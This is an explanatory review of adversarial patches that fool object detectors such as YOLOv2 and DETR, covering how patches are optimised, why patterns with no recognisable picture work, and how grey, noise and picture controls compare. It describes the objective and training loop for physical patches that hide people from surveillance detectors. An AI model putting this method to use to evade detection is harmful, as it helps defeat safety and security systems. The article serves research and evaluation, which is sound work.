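# Why meaningless adversarial patches fool object detectors, and whether a patch needs recognisable content

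## What is an adversarial patch, and what does it mean to call one meaningless?

An adversarial patch is a region of an image, often a square or rectangle, whose pixels an attacker has computed to cause a neural network to make a mistake. The attacker can paste it into an image file, or print it and carry it in front of a camera. Much of the research on patches concerns object detectors, programs that find and label people, cars and signs in a picture. Some patches that work against detectors look to a person like blotches of colour, and others look like a dog or a painting.

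### What a detector outputs

An image classifier returns one list of class scores for the whole picture, while a detector returns a set of boxes, each with a position, a class label and a confidence. The detector scores far more boxes than it reports. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (Hoory, Shapira and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps for YOLOv2, a fast detector used in many patch experiments. The network divides the image into a grid and predicts five candidate boxes per cell. For each candidate, it outputs a position and size, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a probability for each class. The program discards candidates whose objectness is below a fixed threshold. Non-maximum suppression then keeps only the most confident of several overlapping boxes, so that one person produces one detection.

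Having so many candidates makes a detector harder to fool than a classifier. Wu, Lim and colleagues point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) that hundreds or thousands of them usually overlap with an object. If a patch lowers the score of only one, non-maximum suppression selects another. To hide a person from the detector, the patch has to lower the scores of all the overlapping candidates.

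YOLOv2 is a one-stage detector, which predicts boxes and classes together in a single pass. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, a region proposal network first gives every candidate region an objectness score, and a second network then classifies the highest-scoring candidates. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a transformer detector that needs neither preset candidate boxes nor non-maximum suppression. DETR has a fixed number of slots, called object queries, that exchange information with each other and with features from the whole image. Each slot outputs either a box with a class or a "no object" label. During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one slot, which discourages duplicates.

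"Objectness" therefore refers to different scores in different detectors. DETR has no objectness score, but its "no object" label serves a similar purpose. Wu and colleagues use the word for all their detectors, but for the one-stage models they mean the "person" class score. *YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8* (2026) describes the output stage of a current YOLO model as two branches, one for classes and one for boxes. A patch against such a model has to change the class scores.

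The families are also merging. YOLO26 can run without non-maximum suppression, as DETR does (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, *Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026). The larger YOLO27 models go further and use transformer decoding, according to the review *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, updated September 2026). Patch research lags behind. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked 11 detectors, and the newest YOLO among them was YOLOv7.

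### How to read AP and attack success rate

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A lower confidence threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision (AP) condenses this trade-off into one number, roughly the area under the curve of precision against recall:

AP = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) · Pᵢ₊₁

Here R and P are recall and precision at successive thresholds, from strict to lax. In AP@0.5, a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together. Mean average precision (mAP) is usually the mean over object classes, though some patch studies also average over detectors.

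A lower AP means a stronger attack when the aim is to hide something. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, YOLOv2 detected people with an AP of 63.6 on unpatched photographs, and their best patch against it reduced this to 10.7. A plain grey rectangle in the same place reduced it to 48, so roughly 16 of the 53 lost points can be explained by covering part of the body.

Attack success rate (ASR) is easier to understand but harder to compare across studies, because they define success differently. Wu and colleagues count a success only if the detector draws no box for the person, and they list a box over less than half of the person as a partial success. Hoory and colleagues, who attacked the detection of a parked car, count a video frame as a success if it contains no detection labelled "car", even if YOLOv2 labels the car "bus". In *MVPatch*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) count any change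 in the detector's output as a success, and an ordinary picture with no attack in it scored 5% in their physical test. Comparing an ASR of 70% in one study with 40% in another may therefore reveal little about which patch is better.

A patch's measured effect also depends on which detector it is tested on. An attacker who has a detector's weights can compute how each pixel of the patch affects the detector's scores. Testing the patch on that same detector, called the source detector, is a white-box test. Transfer is the patch's effect on detectors not used to make it, and it can be stronger in one direction than the other. The YOLOv2 patch of Wu and colleagues cut the AP of a Faster R-CNN model from 82.2 to 21.5, slightly below the 23.5 left by the model's own patch. The Faster R-CNN patch left YOLOv2 with an AP of 22.6, about twice the AP left by YOLOv2's own patch.

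Results for whole families of detectors need the same care. In the white-box tests of Zheng and colleagues, Deformable DETR, a transformer detector descended from DETR, was the weakest of the 11 detectors. Without a defence, its AP for people was 4.56, compared with 65.14 for YOLOv7. In *DisPatch* (2025), however, the original DETR held up better than YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. The models and the sets of attacks differ, so it would be rash to call transformer detectors either safer or weaker on this evidence.

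### Patches and faint perturbations, hiding and appearing

Most early adversarial examples changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. The attacker set a limit ε, and no pixel could move further than that from its original value. A patch reverses the bargain, since the change can be as large as the attacker likes but only inside a small area. If x is the image, P the patch and M a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

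x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ P

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A faint perturbation generally requires access to the image file. A patch can sit in the scene before anyone takes the photograph, and the attacker can make one patch for many scenes. The cost is that people can see it. This is why the question of recognisable content arises for patches at all: a perturbation that nobody notices does not have to look like anything.

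*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a hiding attack, the detector misses an object that is present, such as a stop sign. For the YOLO-style output the paper describes, this attack succeeds if either the box confidence or the class probability drops below its threshold. In an appearing attack, the detector reports an object the attacker has chosen where there is none.

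A patch's goal affects what it has to look like. Zheng and colleagues describe appearing patches as disguised to resemble normal examples of the target object, which makes sense because the detector has to find that object in them. A hiding patch only has to lower the detector's scores, which doesn't require it to depict anything.

### From the toaster sticker to DPatch

The first adversarial patch was an attack on classifiers. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a sticker over random images, positions, sizes and rotations so that classifiers would label an image "toaster" whatever else was in view. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a tabletop as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster,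 which was much less effective than the optimised patches.

"Adversarial Patch" suggests that the patch works because of the classification task itself. A classifier has to give one label to an image that may contain several things, so it learns to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. The paper therefore predicts that a detector would label the patch "toaster" and handle the rest of the scene as usual.

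In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the toaster patch on Faster R-CNN, and the detector still labelled the other objects correctly. The evidence is thin because they show only example images and give no failure rate, but it fits the part of the prediction about the rest of the scene. They attribute the result to Faster R-CNN classifying some 20,000 regions per image, far more than a patch designed to change a single label can affect.

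DPatch was trained on the detector's losses for both box position and class. In the targeted version, training labels the patch's square as the only real object in the image and gives it a class such as "tv". A 20-by-20-pixel patch in the top left corner cut Faster R-CNN's mAP over 20 classes from 75.10 to 0.98, without having to cover the objects that the detector lost. The regions that the detector proposed as likely objects were concentrated in the patch's corner, so DPatch is both an appearing attack and a hiding attack.

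The choice of target class made a large difference, since a patch aimed at "bike" left mAP at about 25. A DPatch made on YOLO also transferred to Faster R-CNN, reducing its mAP to 1.72. The exact figures deserve some caution because Liu and colleagues give an mAP of 0 in their text and 2.90 in their table for the untargeted version on Faster R-CNN. The table's 20 class values do average 2.90, but the detector had stopped working at either figure.

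### Three senses of "meaningless"

The distinction between "meaningful" and "meaningless" patches comes from Zhou and colleagues, who call a patch meaningless if it lacks visual coherence for a human viewer. Their method can make both kinds by changing the weight on a term in the training loss that rewards similarity to a chosen picture. A weight of 0 produces a meaningless patch, and a weight of 2.5 produces a meaningful one, more commonly called a naturalistic patch. The difference is a matter of degree, since their naturalness score, which measures similarity to the chosen picture, rises from about 36 to 81 as the weight increases from 1 to 3. They chose 2.5 after feedback from 20 participants.

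"Meaningless" here means that people see nothing recognisable in the patch. It does not mean that the pattern was never optimised, since every adversarial patch is optimised, unlike a grey square or random noise. Nor does it mean that the network responds to nothing in the pattern and is affected only because the patch covers part of the object. The experiments of Wu and colleagues show why we cannot conclude that a pattern contains nothing the network responds to just because people see nothing in it.

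Wu and colleagues printed their YOLOv2 patch as a poster and photographed people holding it, sometimes the right way up and sometimes upside down. The upside-down poster has the same colours and the same shapes at the same scale, so it should have worked about as well if any texture of that general kind were enough, but it performed poorly. They conclude that the patch exploits "specialized behaviors learned by the detector" rather than a generic weakness.

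A second comparison used a crop from Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, which looks similar to the learned patch, pasted in the same place. YOLOv2 kept an AP of 43.4, much closer to the 48 with the grey rectangle than to the 10.7 with the learned patch. These tests show that the detector's response depends on details of the arrangement that a person would hardly notice or care about, though they do not identify what it responds to. Recognisable content does not guarantee a strong attack either, since the toaster photograph that Brown and colleagues used as a control was perfectly recognisable but a weak attack.

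Hoory and colleagues call some of their patches "semantic", but the word refers to the detector's wrong label, not to a picture in the patch. When they displayed patches on flat screens fixed to a car, YOLOv2 sometimes labelled the car "bus" or "truck". Those mistakes would hardly change how an autonomous vehicle behaves, so the researchers trained patches that suppressed all three labels, "car", "bus" and "truck". YOLOv2 then mostly labelled the car "cake", "boat", "person" or "traffic light".

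Recognisable content might matter for two different reasons, which are often confused. It might help a patch fool the detector, which can be tested by comparing average precision (AP) or attack success rate (ASR) for patches with and without such content on the same detector, at the same size and in the same place. Or it might help the patch escape notice by human observers and by software built to find patches. Brown and colleagues disguised a patch with a tie-dye pattern to make it less conspicuous, and found that it kept much of its effect on the classifier. They also doubted that every attacker would bother with a disguise, since many systems run with no person checking each input, and people who did notice a patch might take it for art.

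## How does optimisation arrive at a pattern with no picture in it?

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, printed a square patch about 40 centimetres across that hides the person holding it from YOLOv2. Their method, AdvPatch, became the usual starting point for hiding attacks. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) still builds on it. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, use an objective of the same form to hide cars from a detector in images taken from above. In these attacks, a program generates the pattern by repeating a calculation many times, without anyone drawing it.

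### The optimisation loop

The patch starts as random pixel values. In each round, the program pastes the patch onto every person in a batch of photographs, at a fixed position relative to the box that YOLOv2 draws around that person. Before pasting, it rotates and rescales the patch by random amounts, alters its brightness and contrast, and adds noise. YOLOv2 then processes the patched photographs, and the program records the highest objectness score in each.

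The program then computes the gradient of that score with respect to the patch. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, giving the rate at which the score would rise if that value rose slightly. The program moves every value a little in the direction that lowers the score, then begins the next round. The detector's weights stay fixed, so only the patch changes.

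Lowering only the highest score in each round is enough to deal with all the overlapping candidates, because once one candidate's score drops far enough, another becomes the highest and the following rounds lower that one. *Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022) instead averages objectness over all candidates. In its preliminary tests on YOLOv3, objectness mattered more to the attack than the class or position parts of the detector's loss.

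### The objective, term by term

As a formula, the loop searches for

P* = argmin_P  E_{x,t} [ maxᵢ sᵢ(A(x, P, t)) ] + β · TV(P)

P is the patch, and P* is the patch with the lowest total. x is a photograph from the training set, t is one random choice of rotation, scale, lighting and noise, and A(x, P, t) is the photograph with the transformed patch pasted onto each person. sᵢ is the objectness of candidate box i, and E is the average over photographs and random changes. TV(P) is the patch's total variation, and β sets the weight of smoothness relative to attack strength. Zheng and colleagues give the same general form for the patches in their benchmark, except that the detector score can also be a class confidence.

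Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(P) = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

Here pᵢ,ⱼ is the pixel in row i and column j. The sum is zero for a single flat colour and very large for television static, so the term pushes a patch towards broad areas of colour with soft edges. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (Lei, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compares each pixel with all eight neighbours to make the patch even smoother.

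Thys and colleagues add a third term, the non-printability score. For each pixel, it measures the distance to the nearest colour in a set that a printer can reproduce:

NPS(P) = Σ_p min_c |p − c|

where p runs over the patch's pixels and c over the printable colours. This term pulls the patch towards the printer's palette and away from colours that only a screen can show.

Both terms come from work on face recognition. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned spectacle frames that made a recognition system misidentify the wearer. They penalised total variation partly because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately, and partly because natural images are smooth. They found that printing and scanning a pattern shifted its pixel values by 22.9 on average, while their faint digital attacks on whole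 faces changed each pixel by only 1.7. An attack that depends on such small changes is unlikely to work once printed.

Neither the printability term nor the total variation term is meant to make the attack stronger. Woo and Lee describe printability as a constraint and keep its weight fixed. They chose a moderate weight for total variation because the patches looked less unnatural and still performed competitively. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) treats printability as a hard limit, based on measured ink colours, and keeps the older printability score only for comparison with earlier work.

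The two terms explain much of why so many patches look like soft blotches in printable colours, but they don't favour a recognisable picture, since a blank sheet of printable grey scores zero on both.

### When a picture does appear

No term in this objective rewards resemblance to anything, so a recognisable image would appear only if it happened to lower the detector's score more than the alternatives the optimisation tried. Attackers who want a picture have to add a requirement, such as the limit on distance from a starting image that Brown and colleagues describe for camouflaged patches. Still, pictures have emerged without an added requirement in at least two sets of experiments, and both support this account.

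Thys and colleagues tried three versions of the detector score: objectness alone, the probability of the class "person" alone, and the product of the two. One of the two patches they show from the product version came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. The detector had learned "teddy bear" as a class, and raising the probability of another class is one way to lower that of "person", so the resemblance helped lower the score. Objectness alone gives the optimisation no reason to favour another class. The patch from that version was less specific to any class, and it was the strongest of the three.

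Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, optimised patches to lower face detectors' confidence in real faces, with no term for what the patch should look like. The patches came to resemble faces anyway, whether the starting image was noise, a lemon, a bottle or a parachute. This happened with four detection frameworks and with several patch sizes and positions. The detectors also detected the finished patches as faces.

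The patch seems to have looked like a face because of which boxes the loss included. Yang and colleagues had counted only candidate boxes that overlapped closely with the real face, so the loss did not penalise detections on the patch itself. When they changed the loss to cover any box with a high score, including boxes on the patch, the patch no longer looked like a face to people or detectors.

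Looking like a face was not enough to make a patch work. On the easiest part of Yang and colleagues' test set, the detector found 73.4% of faces without a patch and 2.7% with a face-like patch optimised from noise. When ordinary photographs of faces were pasted in the same place, it still found between 30% and 40%. With patches from the revised losses, it found between 20% and 26%. This might suggest that the face-like appearance helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect because the patches from the revised losses also had to avoid being detected themselves. Yang and colleagues don't fully explain why a face-like pattern should suppress detection of a real face next to it.

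### A toy example

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of how a pattern resembling nothing can outweigh the sight of a whole person. Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a model's output if they all push it in the same direction.

Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, and the detector reports a person whenever the score is above 1. The visible parts of the body contribute 3 to the score. The patch has 10,000 pixels, and each can take any value from −0.5 (black) to +0.5 (white), with 0 for mid-grey. Half of the pixels have a weight of +0.0006 and the other half −0.0006, with the two weights scattered in no visible order. A mid-grey patch contributes nothing, so the score is 3 and the detector reports the person.

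An attacker can lower the score by making every pixel with a positive weight black and every pixel with a negative weight white. Each pixel then contributes −0.5 × 0.0006 = −0.0003, which is far too little to matter alone. Together they give

3 + 10,000 × (−0.0003) = 0

and the person disappears. The attack doesn't need every pixel to be right. It still works with up to a sixth of them set to the wrong extreme, because the total stays below the threshold.

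Shuffling the same 10,000 values keeps the number of black and white pixels the same, but a black pixel is now as likely to land on a negative weight as on a positive one. The pixels' contributions roughly cancel. Their sum averages zero and is typically about 0.03 in size, so the score stays very close to 3 and the detector reports the person again. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise point out that noise with an average of zero has an expected effect of zero on a weighted sum.

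The successful patch in this example looks like static because it is a negative of the weights, and the weights have no visible order. Gradient descent finds it by adjusting each pixel independently, since the gradient for each pixel is that pixel's weight. A photograph of a dog would do much worse, because its light and dark areas follow the shape of the dog and would match the weights only by accident.

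Goodfellow and colleagues show a real case of this with a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Because the classifier is linear, the signs of its weights determine the most damaging perturbation of a given size. This perturbation has no obvious connection with 3s or 7s to a person, but adding it raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Requiring the patch to be smooth weakens its effect in this example. Suppose each block of two by two pixels must have a single value. The best value then follows the majority of the block's four weights, and some of the contributions inside the block cancel. On average, 37.5% of the original effect remains, which lowers the score only to about 1.9, so the detector still detects the person. The loss would be much smaller if neighbouring weights tended to agree. Since patches trained with a smoothness term fool real detectors,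 those detectors presumably respond at least partly to patterns coarser than single pixels.

### What the toy leaves out

In a real network, a pixel's effect depends on the pixels around it, including those of the person and the rest of the patch. A gradient is therefore reliable only for a small step, so the program has to recompute it in every round.

Researchers disagree about how far the linear picture applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for the same explanation to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption on image classifiers by finding every point on a line between two inputs where a network's response stops being linear. It found significantly more of these breaks in the adversarial direction than in a random one, the opposite of what the linear explanation assumes. The toy example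 is therefore best taken as showing that small aligned contributions can outweigh a large object, not as fully explaining why detectors fail.

Nonlinearity also means that there need not be one best patch. In *Eigenpatches*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2023) trained 375 patches against YOLOv7 from random starts, under five slightly different settings. The patches were similar in strength, reducing mAP from 0.73 to an average of 0.46, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. But when they rebuilt each patch from the eight strongest components of variation across the collection, mAP fell only to 0.58. Even 256 components left it at 0.51. The patches seem to share some structure, but a good part of each one's strength seems to lie in detail that these components miss. Pavlitskaya and colleagues found no clear difference in final success rate between patches that started as black, white, grey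 or either of two kinds of noise.

This account also leaves out the number of candidate boxes. In effect, each candidate has its own set of weights, so a pixel value that lowers one candidate's score may raise another's. Goodfellow and colleagues note a similar difficulty for classifiers with many classes, where usually no single perturbation can line up with every class's weights. A hiding patch is a compromise across candidates, so it will rarely be the best pattern for any one of them.

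Finally, the toy patch never moves. If it shifted sideways by one pixel, each value would be multiplied by its neighbour's weight. Because the weights are in no particular order, this would be as bad as shuffling the whole patch.

### Training for many views

Something similar happens with a real detector. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained a patch at a fixed position in the centre of the image to make YOLOv3 miss every object. It succeeded 95% of the time in that position, but moving it by as little as one pixel reduced the success rate to about 18%. They scored each patch against a plain white square in the same place, so these figures exclude objects that the patch only covered. When they trained the patch at random positions, success at random positions rose to 72.1%, and to 73.5% when the position also varied within each batch.

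The general method is expectation over transformation, which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) developed for classifiers. It optimises the average result over a chosen range of changes that the image might undergo. Earlier attacks optimised an image for a single view and often failed after a small change of angle or lighting. The average can't be computed exactly, so the program samples a few random changes at each step and computes the gradient through them. In the patch objective, this average is the part of E that runs over t.

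"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" reports a test of the method on 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as its target. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of random views. It also labelled a 3D-printed turtle with an optimised surface pattern as "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints.

Robustness to a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the image, which matters much less for a patch than for a faint perturbation. Pavlitskaya and colleagues observed that patch patterns became more sophisticated as the training positions varied more.

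The toy example can't explain how a patch still works when it moves, because its scattered weights average close to zero over all possible shifts, so no arrangement of pixels would have much effect on average. A convolutional network, however, applies the same small filters at every position and passes their outputs through nonlinear functions. A pattern can therefore trigger similar responses wherever it lies, and these need not cancel when the patch moves.

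Variety in training helps only if it resembles the conditions in which the patch will be used. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained patches with changes of position alone and then printed them, the patches failed to push any object below the detection threshold. Adding random changes of colour, lighting, size and rotation to the training raised the success rate to 56.1%. But Woo and Lee found that simulating weather during training did not necessarily improve their patches and could make them worse.

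### Why one patch works on many photographs

The objective also averages over photographs. If a change to a pixel lowers the score for one person and raises it for another, the two gradients largely cancel and the pixel hardly changes. Changes that lower the score across most of the training set accumulate. Sharif and colleagues used the same idea on a small scale, optimising each pair of frames over a set of photographs of the wearer so that it would work despite differences in pose and expression.

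In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that one pattern can work across many unrelated images, which had not been obvious. They found faint perturbations that each made a classifier mislabel most natural images and also worked well on other networks. Their explanation is that the boundaries between classes have related shapes around different images, so a change in one direction can push many images across a boundary.

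Training on more images makes a perturbation much more likely to work on new ones. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) reports that a perturbation trained on 50 images fooled a classifier on 17.1% of new images, compared with 80.2% for one trained on 10,000 images, a fifth of the full set. With few images, the optimisation can exploit chance features of those particular scenes. The same should be true of patches, although the percentages don't carry over because these were faint perturbations of very small pictures.

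A patch has one advantage over a faint perturbation because it replaces part of the photograph instead of mixing with it. The first layers of a convolutional network process small neighbourhoods, so well inside the patch they receive much the same input in every scene, apart from changes of size, angle and light.

The variations a patch tolerates still depend on its training. Thys and colleagues always placed their patch at the centre of the person during training. When it failed to hide someone in their test images, this was usually because it was off centre.

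## Would any image do? Grey squares, noise and ordinary pictures

Grey squares and other unoptimised images show how much of a patch's effect comes from covering part of the object. They also help show whether recognisable content matters, because whether a patch was optimised against a detector is independent of whether people can recognise anything in it.

| | Nothing recognisable | Something recognisable |
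|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | Grey or white square, random noise | Photograph, painting |
| Optimised | Meaningless patch | Naturalistic patch |

Random noise should fool a detector about as well as a trained patch if lacking a picture were enough, and so should an ordinary photograph if containing one were enough.

### Blank squares and noise

In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues tested grey, white and random-noise patches on six detectors, using the INRIA dataset of pedestrian photographs. They treated each detector's own boxes on the unpatched photographs as the correct answers, so every detector started at an mAP of 100. On YOLOv2, mAP fell to 72.66 with a grey square, 69.63 with a white one and 75.03 with random noise. On the other five detectors, it fell to between 59.66 and 78.91 with these patches. Covering the body therefore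 lowers mAP considerably, but a meaningless patch trained on YOLO lowered YOLOv2's mAP to 2.13.

Noise was the weakest control on five of the six detectors. Wu and colleagues found it weaker than grey on all eight detector models. The comparison is imperfect because trained patches usually have broader, smoother shapes than noise, but it shows that random detail doesn't have the same effect as optimised detail.

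Thys and colleagues measured what share of the people YOLOv2 originally detected were still detected, at a fixed threshold, after a patch was added. The share was 87.14% with noise and 26.46% with their best patch. Their patch trained only against the "person" class score left 77.58%, less than ten points below noise, so optimisation can achieve little if it targets the wrong score.

Choosing a better colour for a blank square doesn't help much either. Wu and colleagues searched for the single colour that would do the most damage to YOLOv2, but the one they found left an AP of 48.5, compared with 48.0 for grey.

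Covering a person's centre can't fully explain why the YOLOv2 patch fools FCOS, a detector that scores how close each point is to the centre of an object. When people held up printed posters, FCOS was the detector most vulnerable to the patch, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the poster might work by covering the person's centre. But they also found that plain posters in the same place failed to fool FCOS.

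For some objects, though, a grey patch is enough to cause nearly all the drop in AP. On the Pascal VOC dataset, grey cut the AP for aeroplanes from 77.5 to 3.0 and for birds from 76.3 to 6.4. It also lowered the AP for horses more than a patch that Wu and colleagues trained specifically on horses. The AP fell from 84.5 to 22.7 with grey and to 27.9 with the trained patch.

### What 375 trained patches have in common

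In Bayer and colleagues' eigenpatch study, 375 trained patches cut YOLOv7's mAP from 0.73 to 0.46, but grey patches did not lower it. Across eleven shades from black to white, mAP averaged 0.74. On a stricter measure that also requires closely fitting boxes, the trained patches halved the score from 0.71 to 0.35, while grey patches again had no effect.

Covering people did not in itself lower mAP in this test, so we can use it to estimate how much of the trained patches' effect comes from patterns they share. Patches rebuilt from only the two strongest components of variation reduced mAP to 0.63, which is over a third of the full effect. Patches rebuilt from eight components had more than half of the full effect, and those rebuilt from 256 had about four fifths.

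All the patches started from random values, so the patterns they share did not come from a common starting picture. The patterns may partly reflect the training procedure, however, since 175 of the 375 patches came from a single combination of settings.

Bayer and colleagues also computed components from just two trained patches and used them to rebuild all 375. The average mAP was 0.52, almost as low as with 256 components from the whole collection. They suspect that the rebuilt patches resembled one of the two originals. This makes the earlier result harder to interpret, because a few components may lower mAP by reproducing one strong patch, without capturing anything common to all the patches.

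*Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2024) tested the same 375 patches again on the small version of YOLOv7, and this time grey was not harmless. mAP was 0.96 without a patch, 0.84 with grey and 0.57 with the trained patches, so grey accounts for almost a third of the loss.

### Why the baselines differ

One reason is that the papers used different correct answers. Hu and colleagues, like Thys and colleagues, used the detector's own boxes, which gives a perfect score before the attack and ignores anyone the detector had already missed. A detector starts lower when it is scored against human labels, as YOLOv2 was in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The score of 48.0 they measured with grey looks much worse than the 72.66 Hu and colleagues reported, but in both cases the detector kept roughly three quarters of its starting score.

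The first eigenpatch study combined the two methods. YOLOv7 drew the boxes, and the researchers then removed false detections and the boxes around heavily obscured people. If the detector still drew a box around one of those people, that box presumably counted as an error, which may be why the detector's score started at only 0.73.

Patch size matters at least as much. When Hu and colleagues enlarged one of their optimised patches, the AP of YOLOv4-tiny fell from 95.04 at the smallest size to 1.64 at the largest. At the second-smallest size the AP was 74.60, so the patch was weaker than the grey square in their main test, which reduced the AP to 64.74.

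Studies also define patch size differently. The first eigenpatch study gives the patch's side as 0.75 times the longer side of the person's box. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) uses half the shorter side. For a person whose box is 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, the patch's side would be 225 pixels in the first study and 50 in the second, a twentyfold difference in area. It is surprising that grey squares as large as those in the first study had no effect, and the follow-up's figure of 0.84 seems a safer guide.

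Liang and colleagues also point out that the grey-square control can hurt the most precise detectors most. When the square covers the middle of a person, a detector that draws tight boxes may lose enough overlap with the true box to fail the test, while one that draws loose boxes still passes.

They correct for this by counting an attack's successes only among people the detector still finds behind a grey square. Suppose a grey square hides 30 of 100 people, and the optimised patch hides 80, including those 30. The raw success rate is 80%, and subtracting the grey result gives 50%. But the detector still found 70 people behind the grey square, and the patch hid 50 of them, so the conditional success rate is 71%.

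On this measure, patches pasted into photographs still succeeded 78.3% of the time against YOLO11s, 65.3% against YOLO26s and 61.9% against RT-DETRv2, a transformer detector. Each patch was trained on the detector it was tested against. The gap between trained patches and grey squares therefore exists in newer detectors as well as older ones like YOLOv2.

Fair controls are harder to arrange in front of a camera because people shift their pose and hold each print a little differently. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* combines a flat screen with life-sized cardboard cut-outs, so the image can change while the pose and placement stay the same.

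### Ordinary pictures

Zhou and colleagues tested the plain source pictures that they later used as models for their naturalistic patches. Averaged over eight detectors, mAP was 65.70 with these pictures, compared with 74.05 with grey and 75.09 with noise. The ordinary pictures therefore lowered mAP somewhat more than grey did, but far less than the optimised versions, which lowered it to between 32 and 40.

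The difference between the pictures and grey varied widely across detectors. On YOLOv3-tiny the score was 57.04 with the pictures and 80.69 with grey, and this detector accounts for more than a third of the total difference. On Faster R-CNN the difference was only about one point. The pictures came from an image of a person and one of a sunflower, and Zhou and colleagues give a single set of figures for both. A picture of a person might itself produce a "person" box, which would complicate the comparison.

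The crop from Seurat's painting that Wu and colleagues used has no such clear advantage over grey. It hurt detection more than grey did on all four of their YOLO models, but less on all four of their Faster R-CNN models. The table gives AP or mAP for each control.

| Test | No patch | Grey | Noise | Ordinary picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 43.4 |
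| Wu and colleagues, YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 70.0 | 62.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, Faster R-CNN (R50-FPN) | 82.2 | 50.0 | 59.8 | 51.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, YOLOv2 | 100 | 72.66 | 75.03 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, mean of eight detectors | – | 74.05 | 75.09 | 65.70 |

The most direct comparison uses the same picture before and after optimisation. Xue, He and colleagues (2020), in *3D Invisible Cloak*, pasted a picture of an orange teddy bear onto 602 people whom YOLOv2 had detected. The original picture hid 9.38% of them from the detector, and a patch optimised from it hid 84.81%.

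This comparison also suggests that the patch from Thys and colleagues that came to look like a teddy bear does not work simply because the detector sees a teddy bear instead of a person. YOLOv2 correctly recognised the objects in the source pictures that Xue and colleagues used, yet the plain teddy bear picture hid hardly anyone. A detector can report two objects in nearly the same place, so recognising a teddy bear need not stop it from detecting a person.

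In Zhou and colleagues' test of printed images, an ordinary picture used as a control had a 5% success rate, compared with 13.57% for AdvPatch. When the results are this close, a patch's success rate is hard to interpret without the control's rate.

### Real objects pasted into a scene

The evidence that ordinary content works is stronger when the aim is only to disturb a detector. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into others without optimising any pixels. When they moved an elephant around a picture of a living room, the detector missed a cup and a book in some positions and labelled a chair as a couch. Some of these objects did not overlap with the elephant.

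To measure how common this was, they moved pasted objects across 29 images in small steps and compared the detector's boxes before and after. Under a loose criterion for matching boxes, the pasted object changed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. In most of these cases, it covered one of the original detections. At positions where it covered none of them, the figure was 4.5%, rising to 22.4% under a criterion so strict that a slight shift of a box counted as a change.

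Rosenfeld and colleagues think the main cause is "feature interference", meaning that a detector labels an object partly from whatever else is in or around its box. They demonstrated this with a partly hidden cat that YOLOv3 labelled "zebra". Blanking everything outside the box did not change the label, but when they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Non-maximum suppression may spread the disturbance further, because if one box disappears, an overlapping box that it had suppressed can take its place.

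These failures are real, but they differ from a hiding attack. They include changed labels and shifted boxes, and which object is affected depends on exactly where the pasted object is placed. Rosenfeld and colleagues typically tried about a thousand positions per image, which is a crude search for failures. A hiding patch has to stop the detector from finding a particular object, in photographs that weren't used to make the patch.

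### When the picture shows what the detector is looking for

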